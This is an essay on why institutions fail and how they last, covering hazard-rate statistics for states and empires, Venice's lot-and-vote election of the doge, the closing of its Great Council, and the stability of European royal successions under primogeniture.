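# Designing institutions to last for centuries: how they fail, and whether they could constrain powerful AI

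## What it takes for an institution to last, and how institutions end

An institution is a set of rules and offices that outlives the people who hold those offices. States, churches, constitutions and endowments are all institutions. Founders have often meant their institutions to be permanent, but very few have come close. Half of the 168 empires examined in *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) were gone within about 210 years.

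An institution is stable if it is very likely to keep existing and to keep serving its purpose. Survival alone is a weak test, because an institution can easily keep its name after it stops serving its purpose. The Roman Republic divided power among magistrates who served for a year, largely so that no one man could rule. After Augustus took control in 27 BC, the Romans still elected consuls, the Senate still met, and Augustus claimed to have restored the Republic, but he ruled for four decades. Someone who tracked only names and offices would find no break. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), which catalogues when states began and ended, counts the change from Republic to Empire as an ending.

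### Internal failures and external causes

Institutions fail from within in five main ways.

- Rigidity: nobody changes rules that no longer fit the circumstances.
- Goal drift: another purpose gradually replaces the original one while the form continues.
- Usurpation: a person or group seizes power in spite of rules that should have limited them.
- Succession crisis: people dispute who should hold an office next, and the institution breaks down over it.
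- Incompetence: the selection rules put incapable people in office, or keep them there.

A single collapse can involve several of these failures. Augustus was a usurper, but he succeeded partly because of rigidity, since Rome was governing a Mediterranean empire with rules made for one city. The remedies can also conflict. A rule that nobody can amend is fairly safe from drift but badly exposed to rigidity, and making it easier to amend reduces the rigidity but increases the risk of drift.

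External causes, meaning conquest and disaster, are easy to overrate because they are easier to see in the record than internal ones. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, the archaeologist Tim Kohler describes droughts and catastrophes as often only triggers; whether they bring a society down depends on its internal condition. If a kingdom loses a war while two princes fight over the throne, conquest and the succession crisis arguably both caused its end.

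### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that an institution ends in a given year, given that it has survived until then. It can rise with age, fall, or stay flat. If it stays flat at a value λ, the chance of surviving t years is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

and the arithmetic of long life becomes simple. Take a median life of 19 years, which is about that of a national constitution. Setting S(19) to one half gives λ = ln 2 / 19 = 0.0365, or a chance of about 3.6% of ending in any one year. Now suppose a founder wants a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Setting S(1000) to 0.9 gives λ = 0.000105, about 0.01% a year. That is some 350 times lower.

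| | Median life | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical national constitution | 19 years | 3.6% | 2.6% | practically zero |
| Empire with Ciliberti's average life of 298 years | 207 years | 0.34% | 71% | 3.5% |
| The founder's target | about 6,600 years | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Even the empires, which are long-lived as institutions go, had a hazard about thirty times too high for the target.

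The target is harder still because an institution can end in several ways, and the hazards add up. Solving succession perfectly gains rather little if usurpation remains a threat. Suppose an institution with a median life of 19 years faces seven equally dangerous threats, the five internal failures plus conquest and disaster. If its founders eliminated six of them, its median life would still be only 133 years, and its chance of reaching 1,000 would be about half a percent.

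A flat hazard also means that past survival has no effect on the risk of ending next year, a property statisticians call memorylessness. People's risk of dying, by contrast, roughly doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University, so hardly anyone lives much past 100. But some political lifespans are memoryless. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. That is a hazard of nearly 7% a year, whether an emperor was in his second year on the throne or his twentieth.

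### Whether states grow fragile with age

The largest study of whole states is *The vulnerability of aging states*, by Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues (2023). They analyzed 324 states from MOROS, Kemp's dataset, covering 2000 BC to AD 1800, and repeated the analysis on 291 polities from Seshat, a databank maintained by archaeologists and historians. Kemp defines a state as a set of central institutions that impose rules on the population of a bounded territory and extract resources from it by coercion. They excluded recent states, partly because many have not ended yet.

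Scheffer and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use on patients. If states do not age, their lifespans follow the exponential curve above, with many states ending early and a long thin tail of survivors. In the recorded data, fewer states ended early than this curve predicts, and lifespans clustered around 200 years. The researchers then compared several models using the AIC, a score that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. In the best-scoring model, the risk of ending starts low, climbs for about two centuries and then stays level. Because the risk stops rising, a few states can last a very long time.

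Kemp reports in Bangladesh Post's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the trend remained when the team left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived and often break up over succession. The lead author, Marten Scheffer, said in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that different constitutional forms had very similar chances of survival. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to design a durable state, but a broad label such as "monarchy" covers both good and bad rules of succession, and averaging could hide the differences between them.

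A survival curve doesn't show why states fell. The team proposes mechanisms that could plausibly take two centuries to build up: environmental damage, growing complexity, widening inequality, institutions that enrich a few at the expense of the rest, and conflict within the elite. Scheffer suggests that older states lose flexibility and recover more slowly from each shock, until one causes collapse. Two archaeological cases offer some support for this. Just before a collapse, populations among the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American south-west took longer to recover from shocks such as drought. Scheffer concedes that such examples are not proof, and that the necessary data do not exist for most premodern states.

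The dates are a bigger worry. The eastern Roman Empire could be said to have ended in 1453, when Constantinople fell to the Ottomans, in 1204, when crusaders sacked the city and divided up its territory, or even in the seventh century, when it lost much of its land to the Islamic caliphates. The choice changes its lifespan by centuries. The team ran the analysis with both upper and lower estimates, which helps with disputed years but doesn't settle what counts as an ending. MOROS counts both a change of ruling family in China and the loss of government and writing in Mycenaean Greece as endings. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge offers a stricter version of the dataset, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Kemp also left out thirty polities, including the Venetian Empire and the Papal States, because their dates or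 their statehood were too doubtful. The two databases are also not fully independent, since Seshat was one of the sources for MOROS.

Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, raises a more damaging possibility. Perhaps plenty of states did die young, and nobody recorded them. A state that collapsed after a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find, or historians may have filed it as an uprising, and Seshat mostly samples at intervals of a century, so a short-lived state can fall between two samples. Wand assumes that a state which lasted t years has a chance of 1 − e^(−at) of getting into the data, where a sets how quickly that chance rises. With a constant hazard λ, the recorded lifespans then follow

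e^(−λt) × (1 − e^(−at))

This curve starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls, much like the real data, even though no state in the model ages. It fits MOROS almost exactly as well as the ageing model with the same number of parameters (the AIC scores differ by about 1.1), and it fits Seshat only slightly worse. Wand does not claim to have refuted the ageing result, and the formula for which states go missing is a guess, though a reasonable one. The lifespans alone are not enough to tell which model is right.

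Other counts favour the constant hazard. Arbesman (2011) fitted an exponential curve to 41 ancient empires, with an average life of about 220 years. Ciliberti found the same shape in the larger list of 168, with an average nearer 300 years. That list includes polities that lasted only a few years, such as Queen Zenobia's Palmyrene kingdom and the Third Reich, so it probably suffers less from the gap that Wand describes. Its weakness is that it counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Ciliberti's statistical test also only failed to reject a constant hazard, and it could have missed a moderate rise in the early years.

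It is therefore plausible that states age, but there is a serious competing hypothesis. Neither side finds that states become safer as they get older, and the levelling of risk after two centuries may not mean that individual states stop ageing. In a mixed group of institutions, the fragile ones tend to fail first, so the average hazard among the survivors can stop rising even while each of them continues to age. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), which forecasts coups, explicitly allows for this kind of mixture by multiplying a country's hazard by the probability that the country is at risk at all.

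### A simulation of collapse from within

Elite conflict is the only proposed mechanism that a researcher has built into a full simulation of the premodern world. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) divides Africa, Europe and Asia into regions of about 25,000 square kilometres and simulates their history from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE in two-year steps. Each state has farmers and a small elite of warriors who live off what the farmers produce. A state annexes a neighbouring region when it can bring 20% more warriors there than the current holder. While a state is expanding, its warriors have little reason to turn on one another, because conquest gives them new land to live from and the fighting reduces their numbers.

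Eventually mountains, rivals or the cost of supplying distant armies stop the expansion, but the warrior class keeps growing. Once it reaches 85% of the number that some region can support, the model splits the state into two factions, which fight a civil war, and neighbours may take territory from both. A small state that starts with empty land around it takes about 500 years to reach this point. States that emerge from these civil wars start out more crowded and last only about 200 years.

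Over 32 runs, 30% of the states collapsed in this way and other states annexed the rest. Larger states were more likely to collapse internally, because fewer rivals were strong enough to invade them, and all of the largest empires fell from within. The simulation also accounts for 73% of the variation in where large states actually stood over the three thousand years.

That is impressive for such a simple model, but Bennett built civil wars into it and set the threshold that triggers them. The runs show that elite competition is enough to generate a history much like the real one, but not that it destroyed any particular empire. The model also treats all states as equally well run and has no laws or rules of succession, so it can't test whether better rules could have delayed the crisis. It is least accurate for Europe after 500 CE, where it produces a few giant states instead of the many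 smaller ones that existed.

Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, reach a related result with game theory. In their model, factions within a state choose between accepting the political order and a costly rebellion. A little discontent is harmless until political inequality has built up, but then it can bring the state down suddenly, so a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak had no precise data to test this on, but Ciliberti's figures on territory give it some support. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their full size, stayed there, and ended without visibly shrinking first. Ciliberti attributes this to rare outside shocks, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. An empire's final size can't show which explanation is right, but under both, a large and apparently healthy empire may be close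 to its end.

### Old companies and survivorship bias

Another way to study longevity is to collect institutions that have lasted. Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking, has done this for companies. Rose reports in *The Data of Long-Lived Institutions* that a survey of 5,500 companies more than 200 years old found 3,100 (56%) in Japan. Of the companies over 200 years old, 90% have 300 employees or fewer. Among 1,000 companies more than 300 years old, 23% make or sell alcohol, not counting pubs, restaurants and hotels.

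These numbers don't show whether being small, brewing or being based in Japan helps a company last, because the list contains no companies that died. Among other explanations, Rose suggests that the continuity of the Japanese imperial house held together enough of a system of government for old firms to survive, and that a service business can reinvent itself more easily than one tied to a single commodity. These explanations may be right, but they cannot be confirmed from a list of survivors.

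Inferring the causes of survival from survivors alone is survivorship bias, and the figure on size shows how misleading it can be. In most modern economies, well over 90% of all companies have fewer than 300 employees. If 90% of the very old ones do too, small firms are no more common among the survivors than among companies in general, and possibly less common. The share of old companies in the alcohol business is misleading for the same reason. Suppose a country had 10,000 breweries and 100 bell foundries in 1700, and 200 of the breweries and 5 of the foundries are still open. Breweries would dominate any list of its old companies, even though a foundry was two and a half times as likely to survive.

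The list lacks a denominator, the number of similar companies that started at the same time. Nobody has anything close to a full count of the companies founded in 1700. Scheffer and colleagues at least know when the states in their data ended, though they may be missing states that ended too early to leave a trace.

The same caution applies to the Venetian Republic or the papacy, which historians study partly because they lasted. Venice had an elaborate way of choosing its ruler and survived for about a thousand years, but this does not show that it survived because of those rules. Other cities may have had equally elaborate rules and vanished. Better evidence comes from examining times in an institution's history when somebody tried to seize power or an office fell vacant in a bad year, and asking whether the rules changed what happened next.

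## Venice: a republic that chose its ruler by lot and vote

Venice was an independent city-state from the ninth century until 1797. Its head of state, the doge, held office for life, and from 1268 the Venetian nobles chose him by a ten-round procedure that mixed drawing lots with voting. They used it 75 times with only minor changes, which left a long record of what happened when the office fell vacant. Admirers have often credited the procedure with the republic's stability.

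### Limits on the doge

The Venetians feared a hereditary ruler because they had come close to having one. In principle they elected their early doges, but Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, found that between 810 and 1032 every doge had a direct family tie to another doge, and most came from just three dynasties. A doge could name his son as successor and give church offices to his brothers. Other families could do little except rebel, so political violence centred on the doge's office, which, as History Walks Venice notes, was bad for business.

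In 1026 Doge Otto Orseolo, who had already given two of his brothers high posts in the Venetian church, kept a member of the Flabanico family out of a bishopric. Domenico Flabanico, a silk merchant, led a revolt and became doge himself in 1032. After that no doge could appoint his successor, and each had to accept the decisions of a court of two judges. Neither principle was new, but doges now began to obey them. Puga and Trefler attribute this to long-distance trade, which had made many merchants rich enough that together they could resist a doge.

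The second crisis came in 1172, when a naval expedition against Byzantium failed and a mob killed Doge Vitale Michiel II. His family had held the office for 53 of the previous 75 years. The leading merchants used the vacancy to set up an elected parliament, called the Great Council, and a six-member council that the doge had to consult on every important decision. Each new doge also swore a public oath that listed what he could not do, such as taking state property or judging cases against himself.

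The nobles could rewrite this oath whenever a doge died, while there was no successor in office to object. The Great Council elected five "correctors" to propose changes. Giovanni Florio, writing in *Ateneo Veneto* (2025), describes how the correctors of 1501 reacted to the princely habits of the late doge Agostino Barbarigo. They tightened the bans on accepting gifts and interfering in elections, and set a fine of 1,000 ducats for leaving the lagoon without permission. They made the doge swear a further oath every year before the Council of Ten, the republic's highest criminal court. They also created a magistracy to investigate each doge after his death and penalise any breach of his oath.

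Venice sometimes loosened the limits on the doge and then tightened them again. In 1597 the Great Council let Marino Grimani leave the city three or four times a year, but when he died in 1605 it declared that this had been an exception. In 1688 the nobles elected Francesco Morosini doge while he was commanding the fleet against the Ottomans. After his death in 1694 they banned anyone from holding both offices. The system was fairly good at keeping the rules from becoming rigid, since they came up for revision every seven years or so and the doge they restrained had no say in the changes.

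The nobles also seem to have limited doges' time in office by electing old men. *Long live the doge?* (Smith, Crowley and Leguizamon, 2020) treats a candidate's life expectancy as an informal term limit that no doge could repeal. The 75 doges elected from 1268 served 6.85 years on average, compared with 11.35 for the 43 before them (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007, *Electing the Doge of Venice*). *It's a Doge's Life* (Merelo-Guervós, 2023) dates the main drop to about 1329. Its dataset contains no ages, so it can't show why reigns became shorter, but Smith and colleagues found that the average doge after 1423 was over 70 when elected.

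### The ten rounds

The procedure grew out of simpler ones. In 1178 the assembly chose four men, who chose forty others to elect the doge by majority. In 1229 the forty split evenly, and the Venetians settled the election by lot and raised the number of electors to 41. The 1268 version had ten rounds instead of three. The electorate was the Great Council, which had about 480 men at the time.

| Round | Method | Result | Approvals required |
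|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 men from the Great Council | – |
| 2 | Lot | 9 of the 30 | – |
| 3 | Election | 40 men | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of the 40 | – |
| 5 | Election | 25 men | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 of the 25 | – |
| 7 | Election | 45 men | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 of the 45 | – |
| 9 | Election | 41 men | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Election | The doge | 25 of 41 |

In the elections, each member of the college approved or disapproved of each candidate and could approve as many as he liked. No family could have two members in the same college. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that the process began with two lots rather than one for a practical reason, which is that 480 balls are hard to mix properly in an urn and thirty are easy. They also noticed that every threshold before the last is three quarters of the college, rounded up. At these sizes, even four smaller factions together could not outvote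 the largest one.

An archive index on History Walks Venice's *Doge* page dates two later rules, the minimum age of thirty and the requirement of 25 votes, to 1328. In the same year, the Venetians gave the job of drawing lots to a boy instead of a noble. On election day, the youngest member of the inner council prayed in St Mark's and then took the first boy he saw. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and sent him past the basilica at the right moment.

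### What the lots and the votes each added

Drawing lots made bribery difficult. Nobody could foresee who would be among the final 41, so a briber had to spread his money across the whole council. But a pure lottery could have made anyone doge, including a fool or a man most of the nobles hated. The votes gave popular candidates a better chance and let each college pick men it trusted.

The computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann calculated how this worked out under simple assumptions. Two factions each back one candidate, and nobody changes sides. A faction with enough votes to meet the threshold gives its own members as many places as it can in the next college. If neither faction has enough, they divide the places in proportion to their numbers. The final college decides by simple majority, and the model leaves out the rule about families.

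The nine men left after the second lot are then decisive. A faction with seven of them fills the next college with its own people and, if it has at least 43 members in all, controls every later round as well. If it has two or fewer, the other side has at least seven. With anything from three to six, neither side can reach seven approvals and they have to negotiate. For a minority of f among n electors, with f at least 43, the chance of a forced negotiation is

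P = [C(f,3)·C(n−f,6) + C(f,4)·C(n−f,5) + C(f,5)·C(n−f,4) + C(f,6)·C(n−f,3)] / C(n,9)

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. Take 480 electors and a minority of 138. The chances that it gets exactly three, four, five or six of the nine places are 26.4%, 15.8%, 6.3% and 1.6%, which add up to 50.1%. So a faction with 29% of the council was slightly more likely than not to reach a point where the majority had to bargain with it.

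Its chance of winning the dogeship was about 17%. It would have been zero under simple majority voting, and 29% if the Venetians had drawn a single ballot from an urn. The 17% figure depends on the assumption that deadlocked factions divide the places proportionally, but the formula for negotiation does not depend on that assumption.

In the same model, a briber who buys just over half the electors is certain to win under simple majority voting. Under the Venetian rules, he would have needed about 77% of a large electorate for a 90% chance of victory. A briber who could afford only 29% of the votes would lose under majority voting, but in Venice he would have had that 17% chance. The lots therefore protected the republic against a very powerful conspirator but gave weaker ones some chance of winning.

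The Venetian rules also rewarded broad coalitions. If a winning doge shared a fixed prize among his supporters, the most profitable faction to join under majority voting would be just over half the council, since extra members would only reduce each person's share. Under the Venetian rules, it would be 357 of the 480 members, about three quarters.

Not all ten rounds were necessary for this, since Mowbray and Gollmann designed a seven-round version with almost identical results. They suggest that the extra complexity was "security theatre", a long ritual in which the nobles showed one another that they took the choice seriously and would accept the result. This is speculation, but it could matter a good deal, because a succession rule works only if the losers accept the outcome.

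### High thresholds and the 25 votes

Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, strips the procedure down to one lot and one vote. An assembly of n people, with a minority of m, draws a college of c members by lot, and a candidate needs t of their votes. If neither side has t, Molinari assumes that each wins with a probability equal to its share of the college. Let p(x) be the probability that the minority gets exactly x places. Its chance of winning is

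w = Σ p(x)·x/c (for x from c−t+1 to t−1) + Σ p(x) (for x from t to c)

The first sum covers the deadlocks and the second covers the colleges that the minority controls. With 138 supporters among 480 people and a college of nine, w is 8% if a candidate needs five votes, 21% if seven, and 29% if the vote must be unanimous. Molinari proves that a higher threshold never hurts the minority and that w never exceeds its share of the assembly. The minority wins outright less often when the threshold is higher, but it is much more likely to get a few places in the college than most of them, and with a high threshold a few places are enough to cause a deadlock.

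Majority voting can produce cycles, in which a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The economists Caplin and Nalebuff proved in 1988 that if voters' opinions cluster in a suitable way, a large enough supermajority prevents such cycles, and 64% is always enough. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, showed that the threshold for Venice's final vote agrees with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula and argued that it contributed to the city's stability.

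Twenty-five of 41 votes is only 61%, but the required share is below 64% when voters disagree about few issues. For d separate issues it is 1 − (d/(d+1))^d, so 61% is enough for up to seven. If the theorem's assumptions hold, no rival could have won 25 votes in a straight contest against the man who became doge. One assumption is a large number of voters, and 41 is not many. Nobody in medieval Venice could have derived the theorem, so the Venetian threshold probably matches it by coincidence.

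The threshold didn't prevent manipulation. In 1423 Francesco Foscari, an underdog, got 17 votes in the ninth ballot of the final college and 26 in the tenth. His supporters had allegedly backed a candidate nobody wanted, which enticed other electors to vote for Foscari, and had then switched to him themselves. The trick probably worked because the college considered the candidates one at a time. Later the Venetians voted on all of them at once, which removes most of the reason for such tactics. Foscari ruled for 34 years, longer than any other doge, until the nobles forced him to abdicate.

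### The closing of the Great Council

These rules protected minorities within the Great Council, but not people outside it. Before 1297, families entered and left the council fairly often. Puga and Trefler compiled its membership and found that 47 of the 162 families with seats in the early 1260s had none by the mid-1290s, while 50 new families had joined. Many of the newcomers had grown rich from trade, and some of the old families were losing ground to them.

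On 28 February 1297 the Great Council passed a law that favoured its existing members. Anyone who had sat on the council in the previous four years could stay with the support of 12 members of the Council of Forty, which the older families controlled. Outsiders faced much greater obstacles. In 1319 the nobles abolished elections to the Great Council, and from 1323 a man could join only if his father and grandfather had been members.

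Historians call this the *Serrata*, or closure, although the council more than doubled, from about 415 members to about 950. Some historians think it merely codified existing practice. Puga and Trefler argue that the leading families were buying off the outsiders who could have threatened them. Of the 257 families in the council in 1323, 107 had held no seats in the mid-1290s. Afterwards, the yearly rate at which families left the council fell from 1.2% to 0.14%.

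The nobles then narrowed access to trade. Poorer Venetians had been able to enter long-distance trade through the *colleganza*, a contract in which one merchant supplied the capital and another made the voyage, typically for a quarter of the profit. Commoners took part in 51% of the surviving contracts from 1241–1261 and 27% of those from 1310–1323. In 1324 a law forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Over the same decade the state took over organising the galley convoys, which carried the most valuable cargo, and let only nobles bid for them. Only one of the 34 surviving contracts from 1324–1342 involves a commoner.

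That sample is small, and the drop is less striking in the papers of one notary who worked throughout the change, where it was from 7 contracts in 44 to 1 in 34. Commoners also kept trading in bulk goods on less profitable routes. But later records of the galley trade support the same conclusion. Between 1495 and 1529, thirty men from 17 noble families owned 38% of all shares in the galleys.

### Revolts and the Council of Ten

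The closure probably provoked the most violent half-century in the republic's later history. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and 11 associates forced their way into the Great Council while armed supporters waited outside. Someone had overheard them talking about the plot, and the authorities hanged them that night.

In June 1310 the nobleman Bajamonte Tiepolo and his allies tried to take the city by force. The government survived largely by luck. A defector betrayed the rebels the night before, and a storm cut communications between two groups of them as they marched on St Mark's Square. Historians disagree about whether the rebels opposed the closure or were pursuing personal and family quarrels.

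Within a month Venice had set up the Council of Ten to hunt down the remaining rebels. This emergency body became permanent. It soon had its own police, it kept its membership secret, and as few as 20 families controlled it in the fourteenth century. In 1355 the doge Marino Falier, only months into his reign, plotted to overthrow the nobles and rule as a prince. The Ten uncovered the conspiracy, tried him and had him beheaded within days.

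Venice had a body that could stop a usurper, but it also protected a ruling group that kept getting narrower. The 75 doges elected from 1268 shared only 44 surnames, and 70 came from families that already sat in the council in 1297. The rules prevented the office from passing from father to son, but five members of the Contarini family held it between 1623 and 1684.

Whether this counts as stability depends on which purpose is being judged. The constitution prevented one-man rule for more than seven centuries. The Great Council let a changing class of merchants control their government for about 125 years, before goal drift made membership a hereditary privilege.

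During the long war for Crete, which began in 1645, the republic started selling hereditary seats on the Great Council to rich families, usually for 100,000 ducats. On 12 May 1797, with Napoleon's army at the edge of the lagoon, the last doge, Ludovico Manin, put the French demands to the Council. Too few nobles attended for a legal quorum, but those present voted overwhelmingly to give up power, and the republic ended.

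### Genoa, and whether the procedure explains the longevity

Genoa was also a maritime republic with a doge, and in 1528 it adopted election rules about as complicated as Venice's. Its constitution declared an end to the old quarrel between *nobili* and *popolari*, merged both into a single nobility and distributed them among 28 clans called *alberghi*. A Great Council of 400, drawn by lot with roughly equal numbers from each clan, elected the main officials. The doge now served only two years. To elect one, the Genoese first chose four candidates through several rounds of nominations, lots and two-thirds votes.

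Molinari (2023), in *Much ado about nothing*, simulated these rules with the 1528 membership lists, assuming that each faction voted as a bloc. The old nobles made up 47% of the approved nobility, yet the new nobles had at least a 95% chance of a majority in the Great Council and at least a 91% chance of holding all eight seats among the governors, who ruled alongside the doge. In Mowbray and Gollmann's model of Venice, a faction with 47% of the electors won the dogeship about 45% of the time.

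The difference comes mainly from how many people are drawn by lot. Drawing 400 people from a nobility of 1,500 to 2,000 reproduces the overall balance very closely, and simple majority voting then turns a narrow lead into almost complete control. Drawing nine people leaves much more to chance, and requiring seven of the nine votes forces the two sides to bargain.

The Genoese soon worked around their constitution with an unwritten rule that the office of doge should alternate between old and new nobles. On the few occasions when they ignored this rule, unrest followed. They cut back the use of lots in 1547, which caused new tensions, and abolished the system of 28 clans in 1576. Complex rules alone are therefore not enough to keep the peace. However, the comparison can't show that Venice's better-designed rules did so, because Genoa had stronger and more hostile clans to begin with, and forcing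 them to bargain could have led to civil war. Genoa's rules of 1576 also remained in force until 1797, when that republic fell too.

The dates are also evidence against the idea that the procedure made Venice last. When Venice adopted it in 1268, the city had already been independent for more than four centuries and had stopped doges from naming their successors more than two centuries earlier. Merelo-Guervós also concludes that the election method and the pool of candidates can't explain the republic's stability by themselves. The lagoon, trade profits and the Council of Ten are plausible causes too, and one city's history isn't enough to separate their effects.

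The case that the procedure prevented succession crises is stronger. None of the 75 elections stalled or ended in civil war. If each had carried a 4% risk of breakdown, the chance of all 75 succeeding would have been less than 5%, so the true risk was probably below 4%. The procedure was much less useful against other dangers. The rising of 1310 did not begin with a vacancy, and an informer and a storm did more to defeat it than any election rule.

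## Royal succession: eldest sons, rival brothers and adopted heirs

Venice had a written procedure for replacing its ruler, but the Roman Empire never had one. A man could become emperor as the last emperor's son, by adoption, by a vote of the Senate or at the head of an army, and no law ranked these claims. Forty-three of the 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395, were murdered, killed themselves or died in battle. In a 2020 study, Joseph Saleh, a risk analyst in Georgia Tech's aerospace school, analyzed their deaths with the statistics engineers use for machine failures.

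Roman emperors' risk of violent death was high in the first year, then fell, and rose again after 12 years, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Facts about deaths of Roman emperors* (2020). Machine failures follow a similar pattern. Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, refitted the data with a model in which about a quarter of emperors would never have died violently, and put the turning point at 13 years. In both analyses, a new emperor had about a one in six chance of dying violently within a year. By comparison, a Chinese emperor's reign had a steady 7% chance each year of ending for any reason.

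The explanations for the later rise are speculative. The early peak is easier to understand, since a man who had just seized the throne had shown everyone else that it could be done. Ramos and colleagues also found that coming from Italy or the provinces made no difference to how long an emperor lasted, but that emperors who inherited the throne tended to last longer. The comparison based on inheritance is crude, because a family that could pass the throne on was probably more secure to begin with.

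### Why an heir is both necessary and dangerous

A ruler depends on generals, ministers and nobles who serve him because he rewards them. If nobody knows who will succeed him, they can't count on those rewards after his death. They start looking for a new patron while he is still alive, and the first person to attempt a coup may win the support of the rest.

Naming a successor removes this uncertainty but gives the heir a strong motive to hasten the ruler's death. Courtiers thinking ahead will also gather around him, which gives him the means. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952.

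In 1987 the economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, or inheritance by the eldest son, eases both dangers. Everyone knows who comes next, and the heir is young enough to wait. A simple calculation shows how much his age matters. Suppose that the ruler and the heir would die naturally at the same age, that the heir is g years younger, and that he cares only about his years on the throne. If he waits, he will reign for g years. If he rebels when the ruler has r years left to live, he will reign for g + r years if he succeeds, and die if he fails. Rebellion is worthwhile only if his chance of success is greater than

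g / (g + r)

If the ruler has 15 years left, a brother ten years younger needs at least a 40% chance of success, but a son 22 years younger needs at least 59%. A ruler who is likely to live another 30 years is in more danger, because the son then needs only 42%.

Other rules solve one problem at the expense of the other. In an elective monarchy, the ruler has no crown prince to fear, but the nobles face uncertainty at every vacancy unless they have a procedure as reliable as the Venetian one. Under agnatic seniority, the throne passes to the ruler's eldest brother and then to the younger ones. The next ruler is clear, but he is often old and therefore impatient to take the throne. A ruler who may appoint anyone as heir can delay the choice or change his mind. Peter the Great gave the Russian tsars this right in 1722 and died in 1725 without naming an heir.

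Election and seniority did have one major advantage in that they usually produced adults who could lead an army. Primogeniture could put a child or a fool on the throne. A kingdom that adopted it accepted a greater risk of incompetent rulers in return for fewer succession crises.

### European monarchs from 1000 to 1800

Most Europeans never saw their king, but his death could bring them civil war or invasion, as OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) points out. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs in 42 European states. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

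| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age at accession | 26 | 30 | 35 |
| Average age gap to successor | 22 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| Succeeded by a son | 56% | 25% | 22% |

These raw differences could have other causes, such as a general decline in violence over the eight centuries. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore adjusted for the date when estimating each monarch's risk of being deposed at any given time. The risk was 75% lower under primogeniture than in elective monarchies, and still 63% lower when they also adjusted for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state.

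A harder objection is that the causation may run the other way. Perhaps only kings who were already secure could make the nobles accept their eldest sons. To test this, Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state only with itself, so the estimate came from the 12 states that changed their rules. Compared with election, the hazard was then 66% lower under primogeniture and 2.6 times as high under seniority. Parliaments had seemed to halve the risk in comparisons between states, but they made no clear difference when each state was compared with itself.

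This rules out the possibility that primogeniture was just common in peaceful countries, but an unusually strong king could still have both changed the law and left his descendants a stronger monarchy. The coding may also slightly favor the new laws, because Kokkonen and Sundell counted a law only once it had produced a successor who survived his first year. A primogeniture law that failed at its first use would therefore not count against primogeniture. But they got similar results for long periods of father-to-son inheritance in practice.

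The evidence that the heir's age explains the effect is weaker. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. That fits the crown-prince problem, but a usurper rarely hands the throne to his victim's son, so some of the difference would appear whatever the heirs' motives were. Few records survive of who was next in line at a given moment, so nobody can test this explanation properly.

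Kokkonen and Sundell later studied 27 monarchies in more detail with Jørgen Møller. They report in Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* that primogeniture was also associated with fewer civil wars at successions and longer-lived dynasties. A similar pattern appears in nine modern absolute monarchies. Since 1900, none of the three with primogeniture (Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco) has deposed a monarch, and each of the other six has deposed at least one. This comparison covers only 44 monarchs, so it is suggestive at most.

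It is much less certain whether primogeniture helped whole states survive. At first, it seems to have made monarchs more likely to lose their thrones to foreign enemies, perhaps because more of them were inexperienced. It made such losses less likely only after two or three centuries. Of the 19 states that used primogeniture throughout, ten were still independent at the end of the period. Foreign armies conquered only Mallorca. The other eight lost their independence through unions, mostly because one person inherited two thrones, a risk that hereditary rule itself creates.

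All 11 states that used only election or seniority disappeared, nine of them by conquest. But Serbia, Bosnia and the Byzantine Empire were among them largely because they were in the path of the Ottomans. The Ottomans had no primogeniture either, and Kokkonen and Sundell left them out of the data.

### Kings without sons

Primogeniture works as intended only if there is a son. Medieval custom in most of Europe gave a king's close male relatives a fairly clear place in the succession but often provided little guidance on daughters or their children. If a king had no close male heir, distant cousins, female relatives and foreign princes could all make plausible claims.

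Whether a king has a surviving son is largely a matter of luck, so Acharya and Lee (2019) used it as a natural experiment in *Path Dependence in European Development*. They found that regions whose medieval rulers were short of male heirs had more internal wars and coups, had lower urban density in every century from 1300 to 1800, and are poorer today. In Paris, for example, a single dynasty ruled from 987 to 1316 and built up the institutions of the French state. Naples was richer than Paris in the early Middle Ages but fell behind after civil wars over the succession.

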